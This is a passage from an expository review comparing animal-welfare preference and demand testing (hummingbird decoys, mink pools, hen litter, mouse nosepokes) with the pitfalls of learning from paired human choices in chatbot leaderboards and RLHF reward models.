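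Instead, the decoy shifted the birds' preference toward the competitor. With only two kinds of flower, the birds chose the competitor 59% of the time and the target 41%. With the decoy present, the competitor's share fell only to 54%, while the target's fell to 28%. Under the constant ratio rule, the competitor's share would have been about 49% and the target's about 34%. On average, the birds did not violate regularity, but seven individual birds did, six of them by choosing the competitor more often when the decoy was present. One bird chose the competitor 45 times in 100 without the decoy and 54 times in 100 with it, even though it also chose the decoy 25 times.

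Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended mainly to volume, which varied far more between the flowers than concentration did. The decoy's volume was close to the target's (10 microlitres against 15), so the decoy would have competed mostly with the target. This would explain why the target lost more than its share, but not why seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often than before.

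Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that the set of options affected choices in two more species. The honeybees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar, and adding a third flower changed their relative preference between the first two. The grey jays chose between feeding stations that differed in the number of raisins and the length of the wire tunnel leading to them. Unlike the bees, the jays also violated regularity.

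Grey jays' preferences can also be circular when the birds see only two options at a time. Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, inferred that the birds valued one option less when they compared it with a second option than when they compared it with a third. Offering options in pairs therefore does not remove the problem, because each option is the context for the other.

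The starling evidence is weaker. In *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, Bateson (2002) trained eight birds to peck coloured keys for food. All three keys gave four pellets on average, but one always gave four, another gave two or eight, and the riskiest gave one or ten. As a group, the birds were consistent across pairs and did not violate regularity. Two birds did violate it, one of them by a tiny margin. That bird chose its favourite key 48% and 49% of the time in pairs and 50% when all three keys were lit. One bird showed no preferences. The other seven generally preferred their favourite key to the runner-up more strongly with three keys than with two.

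Bateson points out that this last result has a more mundane explanation, which she calls random dilution. Suppose a bird makes half its choices deliberately, picking A over B by 60 to 40, and makes the other half at random. With two options, A gets 55% of the choices and B gets 45%. Now add an option C that the bird never picks deliberately. C takes a third of the random choices, leaving A with about 47% and B with about 37%. The bird's preference between A and B has not changed, but A's lead, as a proportion of the choices that go to either A or B, has grown from 0.10 to 0.12 because fewer of those choices are random.

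Experimenters randomise the position of each option as a precaution, but this could easily produce the random choices, because a bird that always pecks the left key then chooses at random among the options. Bateson had not recorded which side each option was on, so she could not check whether this had happened. Random choosing does not explain violations of regularity, though, because it never raises an option's share. It also implies that any unwanted third option should have the same effect, whereas Shafir and colleagues found that for honeybees it mattered which option they added.

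A poor third option may also change an animal's choices by making it hungrier, because the animal takes in less food when it spends some of its visits on that option.

Bateson's 2004 review lists seven results from four species, and every one shows an effect of the third option. Her earlier paper mentions a starling study by Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik that found no violations of regularity or of consistency across pairs, but the review does not list it. All of this work concerns food, so extending it to bedding or cages is an inference. The hummingbird experimenters made the target and competitor similar in value because research on people suggested that decoys would then have the most effect. Even so, the average ranking of the flowers stayed the same. A welfare researcher should worry most about close results and about any conclusion that depends on how far apart two options are in value.

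### Substitutes and complements

Context can matter for the more practical reason that some resources serve the same purpose and others are useful only together. When Mason and colleagues offered farmed mink seven resources at once, the animals valued both a water pool and a raised platform above toys, the pool far more so. Bateson suggests that the mink might have valued the toys more if they hadn't already had the pool to play in. Conversely, they might have little use for the platform on a farm with no pool, since they tended to dry off on it after swimming.

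In economists' terms, the pool and toys may be substitutes and the pool and platform complements, though nobody had tested either idea on the mink when Bateson wrote. If both ideas are right, a farmer who cannot provide pools might read the results and buy platforms when the mink would value toys more. Bateson recommends watching how animals use the resources. If mink always go to the platform straight after swimming, researchers should measure the platform's value again without the pool.

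### Rankings built from pairs

Researchers often want to rank more options than an animal can sensibly choose among at once. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, test the options in pairs and rank them with a Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use for reward models. Each option gets a "worth" between 0 and 1, and the worths add up to 1. The method also produces two measures of how far to trust the ranking.

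The intransitivity ratio is the proportion of sets of three options in which an individual's choices run in a circle. Three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so an animal choosing at random would score about 25%. The consensus error measures disagreement between individuals. It is 0% if they all make the same choices and 100% if they split evenly on every pair of options.

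| Who chose | Options | Consensus error | Intransitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mice | Almond milk, apple juice, water, sour and bitter liquids | 16% | 0% |
| 11 mice | Water and weak sugar, salt and acid solutions | 85% | 32% |
| 6 macaques | Grape and banana juice, water, salty and bitter liquids | 20% | 0% |
| 25 people | Seven pictures, from very pleasant to very unpleasant | 34% | 2.8% |
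| 48 people | Seven pictures, more alike in pleasantness | 63% | 4.4% |

The method clearly works when the options are very different. For the first set of pictures, the ranking also correlated at 0.96 with other people's direct ratings of pleasantness. But the mice's choices among the weak solutions were no more orderly than coin flips, and the resulting ranking placed the weaker of two sugar solutions above the stronger. The model still assigns a worth to every liquid in that set, so a reader who saw only the worths might take the ranking seriously.

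The number of pairs grows from 10 for five options to 45 for ten, so Pfefferle and colleagues also tested how many comparisons researchers could skip. They removed one liquid from the mouse data, put back only some of its comparisons and filled in the rest at random, repeating this 200 times. Almond milk returned to its known place at the top in 99% of runs when only its comparison with water was missing, but in just 26% when the missing comparison was with second-ranked apple juice. The comparisons that are most important to keep are therefore sometimes those between closely ranked options, which researchers cannot identify until they have some idea of the ranking.

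The software can also discard simulated results that contain too many circles. Doing so makes the rankings tidier but assumes the consistency that the intransitivity ratio is supposed to check. Neither measure tests regularity. A mouse could choose consistently across all ten pairs and still choose differently when offered all five bottles at once.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

AI researchers have a much larger set of pairwise choices to examine. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the scores determine how often A should beat C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

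As expected, the rule failed for closely related models. With ties set aside, votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as Bradley–Terry would predict if the gap between their scores were 37% larger, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The equivalent figures were 26% for different sizes of one model and 12% for other models from the same company. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 untied votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

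Near-copies produce this effect because they share most of the features a voter might like or dislike. The economist Gerard Debreu illustrated this in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them can ignore the piece and compare the few details that differ, so the slightly better recording wins most of the time. When the choice is between either recording and a different kind of music, it depends on taste, and the result is closer to even. Similarly, a hen might nearly always pick the deeper of two otherwise identical litter floors, while her choice between either floor and an outdoor run might vary with the weather. A single score for each floor could not fit both patterns.

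The wording of the answers supports this account. In a newer set of about 136,000 votes, votes were more decisive when the two models' answers were worded more alike. Once Bakshi and colleagues had allowed for wording, whether the models were related added little, though it still mattered in an older set. Related models tied in about 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so voters either saw no difference between near-copies or agreed fairly well on which was better. The multipliers in the newer votes were smaller, from 1.15 to 1.24, and less certain. The figure for versions of one model also depends on how the analysis treats ties.

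Correcting for all this barely changes the leaderboard. In the older data, no model moved more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company checking whether its new version beats the old one, because the scores make the two look closer than they are. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would give a win rate accurate to within roughly three percentage points.

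Reward models may have the same fault, since developers fit them with the same formula and often train them on two answers from one model, which are about as similar as two answers get. Bakshi and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis, because a leaderboard scores a model across thousands of different requests, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one request. A failure that comes from combining requests might therefore disappear. In an older collection of human choices between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the part of the data that developers would train on.

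Arena votes cannot fully test Luce's axiom, because voters see only two answers. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models judge two or three answers at a time. One set contained an answer, its near-copy and a dissimilar third answer. In the comparison set, an unrelated answer replaced the near-copy. The near-copy took votes mostly from the original, which raised the third answer's odds against the original by about 10%. When the analysis compared choices only within the same request, the average effect fell to about 3% and could have been zero, though two of the judges still showed it clearly. In data from people who rated several answers on one screen, the shift was clear for only one pair of models.

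The suggested explanation for the hummingbirds is similar. The decoy may have competed mainly with the flower it most resembled. But the judges' choices are evidence that relative preference changed, not that regularity was violated. It is still an open question whether adding a poor third chatbot answer can make people choose an existing one more often, as the decoy did for some of the birds.

### Pooling different people into one score

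Annotators who see two answers at a time have no third answer to distract them, but a third answer can still change the result when developers combine different people's choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue.

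If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. If green is added and everyone compares every pair, red beats green five times and blue twice, for seven wins, while blue beats red and green three times each, for six. Red now has the highest total, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This way of counting wins is a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. A Bradley–Terry model produces the same order if developers collect every pair equally often, so an AI trained on these choices would learn to favour red.

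The arithmetic is the same as in Bateson's example, with people in place of dimensions. An animal that adds up ranks across comfort and dust can change which of two beddings it prefers when a third appears, and a reward model that adds up wins across people can change which of two answers it scores higher when a third enters the training data. The comparison is an inference, since Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not discuss animals.

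They consider red the wrong result because most people prefer blue, and they propose a different voting rule that would choose blue. That is debatable, since nobody ranked red last and two people ranked blue last, so red may be a decent compromise. It is harder to defend letting the outcome depend on whether anyone happened to generate green, and in RLHF the outcome often depends on which answers a model wrote.

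Pooling people's preferences can also produce a circular ranking, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person prefers red to blue to green, another prefers green to red to blue, and a third prefers blue to green to red. Two out of three then prefer red to blue, two out of three prefer blue to green, and two out of three prefer green to red. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain why no scores can fit these majorities. In a Bradley–Terry model, each two-thirds majority requires the preferred colour to score about 0.69 higher. Those gaps add up to about 2.08 around the circle, but the gaps between any three scores must add up to zero. The best-fitting model therefore scores the colours equally and predicts an even split for every pair.

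Dong and colleagues add that a more discerning reward model does not solve this problem, because the more differences between answers it can detect, the more of these circles it has to fit. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest for a model of intermediate detail.

Pooling can also let many weak preferences outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer A, with a score gap of 0.4, and each picks it 60% of the time. Another 10 strongly prefer B, with a gap of 6, and almost always pick it. Overall, people choose A 54% of the time, but the average score gap favours B. A population in which everyone mildly prefers A could produce the same 54%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers cannot in general recover the average score from anonymous choices. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard method can give too much influence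 to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

### Why pairs cannot show who disagrees

Pairwise choices cannot reveal the different groups of people in the data, as Raheja and Pochhi noted, so a developer cannot solve these problems by using such choices to find the groups and train a model for each. For example, suppose half the annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice, which might make a good compromise, is B in the first population and A in the second. More pairwise votes would not distinguish the two populations, but asking each person to rank all three answers would do so almost at once.

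Even a single even split has several possible meanings. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three of them and show what extra evidence would distinguish them:

| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with themselves when asked again | People say "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
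| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The ordinary record of choices looks the same in all three cases, but a developer should respond differently to each. If people are unsure, averaging more votes will help. If they want different things, the model should adapt to the user. If they want neither answer, the developer needs to ask a different question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking some people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and that allowing "neither" shows how many have no preference between the answers. They tested this only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their lasting preference. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than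 they are.

Animal researchers often collect both kinds of evidence. Pfefferle and colleagues repeated each pair of liquids with the bottles swapped, and the mice carried identity chips, so the researchers knew which animal had made each choice. An animal can also decline to choose. Pfefferle and colleagues describe an earlier test by Habedank and colleagues in which mice known to prefer almond milk visited both arms of a T-maze equally often, which suggested no preference between almond milk and apple juice. But the mice rarely drank anything, and the experimenters concluded that the maze was unsuitable for the question.

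### Options nobody offered

Allowing "neither" shows that something is missing from the test, but not what it is. Hughes and Black's hens leaned towards chicken wire when the alternative was another wire floor. That result could not have shown that hens prefer litter to wire, because the cage had no litter. Similarly, if Mason and colleagues had left out the pool, they would have had no evidence that mink want to swim. They might have found that mink value toys highly, and taken this as evidence about toys alone.

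Anyone who designs a preference test has to guess what the animal might want. Guessing well is hardest for wants that people do not share or that barns have never provided for. Using more animals and more trials will rank the options in the test more precisely, but will give no information about options that were left out.

In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare. If both answers give confident advice when the person would have preferred a clarifying question, the annotator can only pick the better advice. The reward model then learns from that choice as it would from a choice between two excellent answers, because its training depends only on the difference between the scores it gives them. Two answers from the same model also tend to be similar, so the annotator may be choosing between slight variations of an answer the person didn't want.

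Raheja and Pochhi note that training methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, get no signal about good answers missing from the set. Methods that have the model write new answers during training can produce some of them, but the reward model's score for a new kind of answer is an extrapolation until someone compares that answer with others. Developers can also ask annotators to write the answer they would have preferred, which provides evidence that a choice between the existing answers cannot.

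## Measuring how strong a preference is

Even a choice test that includes everything an animal might want only ranks the options. A hen that always picks litter over wire may value it slightly more or a hundred times more. Fraser and Matthews explain that even slight preferences show up clearly because the same animals usually meet all the options at the same time and in almost the same place, which removes much of the random variation that would hide a small effect in other experiments. A statistically convincing result can therefore come from a preference that hardly matters to the animal.

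To find out how much it matters, researchers make the animal give something up.

### Weighing one preference against another

In 1983 Dawkins proposed comparing a preference with one that researchers understand better, such as the preference for food. Researchers call this titration, after the method chemists use to measure one solution by how much of another will balance it. Dawkins trained hens to choose between two cages from a common starting point. One cage had litter, which hens use for dust-bathing, but no food, and the other had food but no litter. The hens chose after zero, three or twelve hours without food.

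Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020) report in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* that hens normally went to the litter, but hens that had gone without food went to the food. Fraser and Matthews report that, under the test conditions, the hens were about as motivated to dust-bathe as they were to eat after three hours without food.

Expressing the value of litter in hours of hunger compares it with something familiar, but hours of hunger are not a true scale. A hen may not be twice as hungry after six hours without food as after three. So if litter balances three hours of hunger, a resource that balances six is not necessarily worth twice as much.

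Dawkins also tested hens' preferences by limiting their time. The hens spent two, four or eight hours a day in a pair of joined cages, one with food and water and the other with litter, and had no access to food or litter for the rest of the day. They spent considerable time on the litter when they had eight hours, but cut that time in order to feed when they had only two. Food evidently took priority when time was short, but the hens had also gone 22 hours without food, so shortening the sessions made them hungrier as well as limiting their time.

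### Demand curves and elasticity

Economists have a more general method, which Dawkins suggested adapting for animals. A demand curve shows how much of something an individual obtains at each price. For an animal, the price is usually work, such as pressing a lever or pushing a heavy door. The slope of the curve gives the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount obtained for a one per cent change in price:

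e = d ln Q / d ln P

Here Q is the amount obtained, P is the price and ln is the natural logarithm. In an invented example, an animal obtains 100 units of food and 100 units of company a day when each unit requires one lever press. The experimenter then raises the price of both to ten presses per unit.

| Invented example | Obtained at 1 press | Obtained at 10 presses | Elasticity | Total presses, before and after |
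|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 100 | 80 | ln(0.8) / ln(10) = −0.10 | 100, then 800 |
| Company | 100 | 10 | ln(0.1) / ln(10) = −1 | 100, then 100 |

The logarithms are necessary because the change in price is so large. Dividing a 20% fall by a 900% rise would give −0.02 for food, which is much too small.

The last column shows that the animal works eight times as hard to keep most of its food. For company, it does the same amount of work as before and accepts a tenth as much. Economists call demand inelastic when elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. Dawkins suggested that inelastic demand would identify an animal's necessities and elastic demand its luxuries.

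Matthews and Ladewig (1994), in *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, measured how much pigs would work for different rewards. The pigs pressed a plate with their noses to get food, contact with another pig or the opening of a door, and each reward required between 1 and 30 presses. When food required more presses, the pigs pressed more and obtained a fairly constant amount. They did not do this for social contact, so they got less of it as the requirement rose. Demand for the door opening was the most elastic, meaning that it was the most sensitive to the number of presses required.

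Animals can have inelastic demand for things they don't need to survive. Kahnau and colleagues describe work by Sherwin in which mice pressed a switch to reach a running wheel or a system of tunnels. When each visit required more presses, the mice visited the tunnels less often but kept visiting the wheel as often as before. Matthews, Temple and Foster (1994) found in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. Dawkins gave the example of a caged bird whose wild relatives migrate in autumn. The bird has enough food and does not need to migrate, but its urge to do so may still be strong enough to make it suffer.

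### What mink would pay for a pool

Fur farmers keep mink in wire cages about 90 cm long, with a nest box, food and drinking water. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and hunt partly in water. Opponents of fur farming said the cages frustrated the animals, while others cited farmed mink's good health and breeding as evidence that they had adapted. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) measured how hard the animals would work for some of the things they lacked.

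Eight male and eight female mink each lived in a farm cage connected to seven compartments of similar size. These gave access to:

- a pool of water 20 cm deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel
- unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and packaging, which the researchers changed every day
- a second nest site, made of a wire box of hay
- toys such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
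- nothing, to measure the value of extra space alone

A mink had to push through a one-way door to enter a compartment. The researchers added no weight to the doors for the first week, then raised the weight by 250 grams a week to 1.25 kg. They recorded visits around the clock. The mink lived in the apparatus throughout, an arrangement called a closed economy, so they could not wait for free access after the test.

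The researchers measured value in four ways. Besides elasticity, they recorded the heaviest door each mink pushed to reach a resource (its reservation price) and the total work it did for that resource. They also calculated the consumer surplus, the difference between the effort a mink would have been willing to make and the effort it did make. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

Next, the researchers blocked access to one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when they blocked access to food and by 34% when they blocked access to the pool. It did not rise when they blocked the second nest site or the empty compartment, so a closed door alone did not cause the rise.

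*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* concludes that losing the pool was as stressful as losing food, but this is less certain. The manuscript gives a test statistic of 2.47 for the difference between the two responses and calls the difference non-significant. Elsewhere it counts a statistic of 2.45 from the same number of animals as significant, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Cortisol also rose most in the mink that became most active when the pool was closed, so exertion rather than stress may explain some of the rise.

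Later studies disagree about the stress response. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews one study in which cortisol rose after researchers closed the bath and another in which it did not, although the mink scrabbled at the blocked entrance. Mink like to drink from the bath, so those shut out of it may drink less, which can itself raise cortisol. The evidence that mink will work to swim is firmer. They still did so in an experiment that gave them a bowl of easily drinkable water without having to work for it.

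Averages can hide large differences between animals. In one study that Vinke and colleagues describe, 14 of 40 mink with a bath never entered it.

### When the measures disagree

The mink result was easy to interpret because the pool ranked first on every measure. The ranking of other resources can depend on the measure used. The table shows how many times a day an imaginary animal visits each of three resources at each level of effort required to reach it.

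| Invented example | Resource A | Resource B | Resource C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at 10 presses each | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Visits at 20 presses | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Visits at 30 presses | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Visits at 40 presses | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Visits at 50 presses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elasticity from 10 to 40 presses | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum price paid | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Consumer surplus at 10 presses | 150 | 430 | 100 |

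Resource A has the least elastic demand, B has the largest consumer surplus and C has the highest maximum price. The animal makes all five visits to A even when each takes 40 presses. When each takes only 10, it saves at least 30 presses per visit, so the surplus for A is at least 150. For B, it would make 40 presses for each of ten visits, 30 for each of another three, 20 for each of another seven and only 10 for each of the other twenty. The surplus for B when each visit takes 10 presses is therefore 300 + 60 + 70 + 0 = 430.

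An experimenter who can provide only one resource would therefore choose differently depending on the measure. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue that consumer surplus should usually be more valid than price elasticity, for three reasons:

- **Elasticity ignores how much the animal has to pay.** It depends only on ratios, so an animal that keeps up its visits as the price rises from 1 press to 4 gets the same score as one that keeps them up from 100 presses to 400.
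- **It confuses determination with being easily satisfied.** Demand may be flat because the animal will work hard to keep its usual amount, or because it had little use for more when the price was low.
- **It gives each resource a single value.** The first visit of the day may be worth far more to the animal than the fortieth.

Consumer surplus, like price elasticity, does not account for the animal's "income", meaning how much time and energy it has to spend. Measuring consumer surplus can also take a long time, because the experimenter has to keep raising the price until the animal gives up.

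In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022) tested how hard mice would work to avoid quinine, a bitter liquid that had come last in earlier choice tests. Mice could drink quinine after one nosepoke at a sensor, or make more nosepokes to get water. The number required for water rose by one each day. After 64 days, ten of the 12 mice were still working for water, and the researchers stopped. The mice clearly had a strong aversion to quinine, but nobody knows the most nosepokes they would have made to avoid it.

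Measures of preference strength can also conflict in real experiments. Hansen and Jensen, whose work Vinke and colleagues review, let mink press a lever for a water bath or a running wheel. Elasticity was about the same for both, but the mink wanted more of the wheel before they were satisfied, and the researchers concluded that the mink valued the wheel more.

A study of turkeys shows a similar conflict. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020) gave 24 birds access to feed, fresh shavings, two kinds of soiled shavings or a bare rubber mat through a door weighted with 0%, 20% or 40% of a bird's average body weight. The added weight had no detectable effect on how likely the birds were to enter for any of the five resources, so an elasticity calculated from these visits would have been near zero for both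 feed and the rubber mat. But feed was the only resource for which every bird pushed the heaviest door, and the birds entered 88 times for feed, compared with about 29 times for each type of floor. The flat demand curves therefore did not mean that the birds valued the floors as highly as feed.

### What a payment buys

In the mink experiment, each push on a door gave the animal one visit of whatever length it chose, so it could save effort by visiting less often and doing more each time. Cooper and Mason had found in 2000 that when entry took more effort, mink visited the pool less often but swam more times per visit. Suppose a mink makes 20 visits of two swims each, then switches to ten visits of four swims when the effort required quadruples. Its elasticity is −0.5 if we count visits but zero if we count swims, because it swims 40 times either way.

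Experimenters can prevent this by fixing how much an animal gets each time it meets the requirement for access. In the quinine experiment, a mouse got ten seconds of drinking, then had to leave and meet the requirement again for more. That suits drinking, but an animal that wants to rest or dust-bathe may get little from a few minutes at a time. *Models of motivational decision-making and how they affect the experimental assessment* (1997) recommends that researchers avoid cutting behaviour short and that the amount an animal receives vary with what it does to get it. These recommendations can conflict, because a mink that may swim for as long as it likes can spread the effort of opening a heavy door over a longer swim.

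The same paper warns against using time spent as the only measure of how much of a resource an animal consumes. Vinke and colleagues describe two studies in which mink spent only 1.4% of observations in or around a bath. Yet other mink worked hard to reach one, so a short swim may be all that a mink wants.

*The use of demand functions to assess behavioural priorities in farm animals* (Jensen, Pedersen and Ladewig, 2004) reviewed experiments on these problems and concluded that elasticity could still show which behaviours matter more to an animal, as long as researchers check that the set-up gives valid estimates. These checks are important because the set-up can change the results. *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008) cites experiments showing that the length of each reward and the time since the last one affect heifers' demand for rest, and that isolation affects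 how hard pigs work for food and straw.

### What else the animal has, and how it has to pay

An animal will work less for something if it already has an adequate alternative. The mink valued the second nest site less than the pool, but their home cage already had a nest box, so their low demand is weak evidence of how hard they would have worked for their only nest. Similarly, the turkeys always had soiled shavings in their home compartment, so the test measured how much they valued a different floor, not how much they valued having any litter.

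An animal's circumstances also affect how hard it will work for something. *Models of motivational decision-making* contrasts a well-fed animal with many things to do and little time with an underfed animal that has plenty of time in a barren cage. How hard the first animal works for something may be a poor guide to what would help the second. Farmers and welfare scientists should therefore be cautious about applying results from a well-equipped laboratory to an ordinary farm.

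The task can also be a bad match for the reward. Hens naturally peck for food and walk into new areas, but Lagadic and Faure made them peck a key to move a motorised wall and enlarge their cage. Fraser and Matthews question whether this captured the hens' desire for space, since the hens might have worked harder if they could have walked to it. Patterson-Kane and colleagues cite a study by Hansen and colleagues in which the type of task affected the slope of mink's demand curve for food. An elasticity measured with a lever is therefore not directly comparable with one measured with a door.

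Some animals may also find a task physically difficult. Monckton and colleagues suggest that breeding for large breast muscles may have limited what turkeys can physically do. A turkey that leaves a heavy door shut might want what is behind it but struggle to push it open.

An animal may also fail to work for a reward because it has forgotten the task or grown too old for it. The mouse experiment ran from November 2019 to August 2020, so the researchers repeated the first test at the end. All seven remaining mice still worked for water, making up to eight nosepokes before the researchers stopped. The others had died or had health problems unrelated to the experiment. This gave Kahnau and colleagues good reason to think the mice had stopped working in the later tests because of the liquids on offer.

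### Working for what is free

These methods all rely on the assumption that animals would rather avoid work. Yet many species will work for food even when the same food is freely available beside them, which researchers call contrafreeloading. Franks takes this as evidence that animals value effort and learning for their own sake. If so, a mouse that presses a lever 16 times to enter an interesting cage may want to enter less than the presses suggest, because some of the pressing may be part of the reward.

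Franks also argues that tests in which animals must work for access to resources underestimate the value of having a choice at all. To take part, an animal has to learn how the apparatus works, explore the options and decide what to work for, so it already has choice, control and something to do. Researchers could test whether it would work for further choices, but not how hard it would have worked to escape a life with almost none. An animal in a barren cage might benefit more from being able to make decisions than from any single resource it could choose.

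The tests do not have this problem with bedding or a pool, because the experimenter can withhold those until the animal works for them. For choice and learning, Franks recommends methods that demand fewer decisions. One is the conditioned place preference test, in which an animal has an experience in a particular place and the researcher later measures whether it spends more time there. The animal doesn't have to work for the experience, so the researcher can't compare the effort it would make for that experience with the effort it would make for a pool. Franks accepts that it may be impossible to rank everything an animal wants on one scale.

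*Measuring motivations and preferences in dairy cattle* (2023), a review of 345 papers, found demand methods in only 1% of assessments of preference and 5% of assessments of motivation. Simple choice tests made up 80% of the preference assessments. The demand studies were smaller on average, which the review attributes to their complexity. Animal scientists have good methods for measuring strength of preference, but much of their evidence, at least for dairy cattle, still consists of simple choices.

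### Why choices cannot always identify the better AI model

AI developers who collect only paired choices also don't learn how strong each preference is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that this missing information can prevent developers from finding the best model. They call choices "ordinal" feedback because choices give only an order. They use "cardinal" feedback to mean measures of how much better one answer is than another.

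In their main example, model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on two other questions. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 points and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6 points.

The proof generalises this:

1. Two models give the same answers to every request except two. The first model is better on one of these requests, and the second model is better on the other.
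2. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but disagree about which request matters more. One therefore prefers the first model, and the other prefers the second.
3. Both developers make exactly the same choices between answers, so their data are identical.
4. A training method that uses only those data has to select the same model for both developers, so it selects the wrong one for one of them.

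Collecting more choices between answers would not help, because the developers would agree on those as well. The problem can arise even when a developer wants to satisfy only one person, so it is separate from the difficulty of combining different people's preferences. Choices are enough to identify the better model if it is better on every request, and the proof does not show that choices usually select the wrong model.

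How often people choose one answer over another can be a misleading measure of how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical answer with one. Nearly everyone would also choose accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model, which infers scores from choice frequencies, would give these two improvements about the same score gap. The frequencies here depend on how easily people can tell which answer is better, and even an unimportant difference can be very easy to see. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency for that pair.

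A developer could manually give medical answers more weight. This might work well for risks the developer has thought of, but it would not help with an important request in a category nobody had marked as important.

### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. Money, like food in Dawkins's titration, provides a familiar standard for comparing unlike things. Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Naming a price took them roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

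The prices were sensible in at least the two cases the paper prints. One annotator gave a high price for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures. The price was near zero for a pair of answers about the term "nuclear family", both of which were acceptable.

Whitfill and Slocum then adapted direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The usual version widens the gap between two answers' implied scores in favour of the one the annotator picked. Their version trains the model to make the gap match the price. On judgements held out of training, its average squared error in predicting prices was 56% lower than the usual version's. Some of this improvement may come from learning the scale of the prices, since the usual version isn't trained on prices.

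They ran three further experiments:

- **Choosing between two known models.** Annotators priced the answers to three requests on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. The method using prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method using choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the figures were 92% and 33%. But the annotators had already priced the individual answers, which may have influenced their overall verdict.
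- **Training on simulated preferences.** A reward model stood in for the annotators. Training on the exact differences between its scores gave an average score 50% higher than training on its choices alone. Human prices would be much noisier than these.
- **Training on the human prices.** Both methods favoured the better answer about equally often, in 51.1% of cases for choices and 51.6% for prices. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher prices, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%.

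The last experiment also shows that the new method did better than the usual one on substance but worse on style. Where the answers differed in substance, it favoured the better one in 47.2% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the usual method. Where they differed only in style, it did so in 55.6% of cases, compared with 66.7%. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was used to separate substance from style. The trade-off is intended, since a model with limited capacity to improve should improve first where it matters most. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, which is a large relative gain, though both models still lost nearly every time.

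### Stated prices and paid prices

Whitfill and Slocum's method resembles an animal demand test, except that their annotators stated a price without paying it. A mink that pushed a heavy door spent energy and then got to use the pool, whereas an annotator who wrote down a high price lost no money and may have had no use for the better answer. The comparison with animals is an inference, but Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that collecting real money would be ideal.

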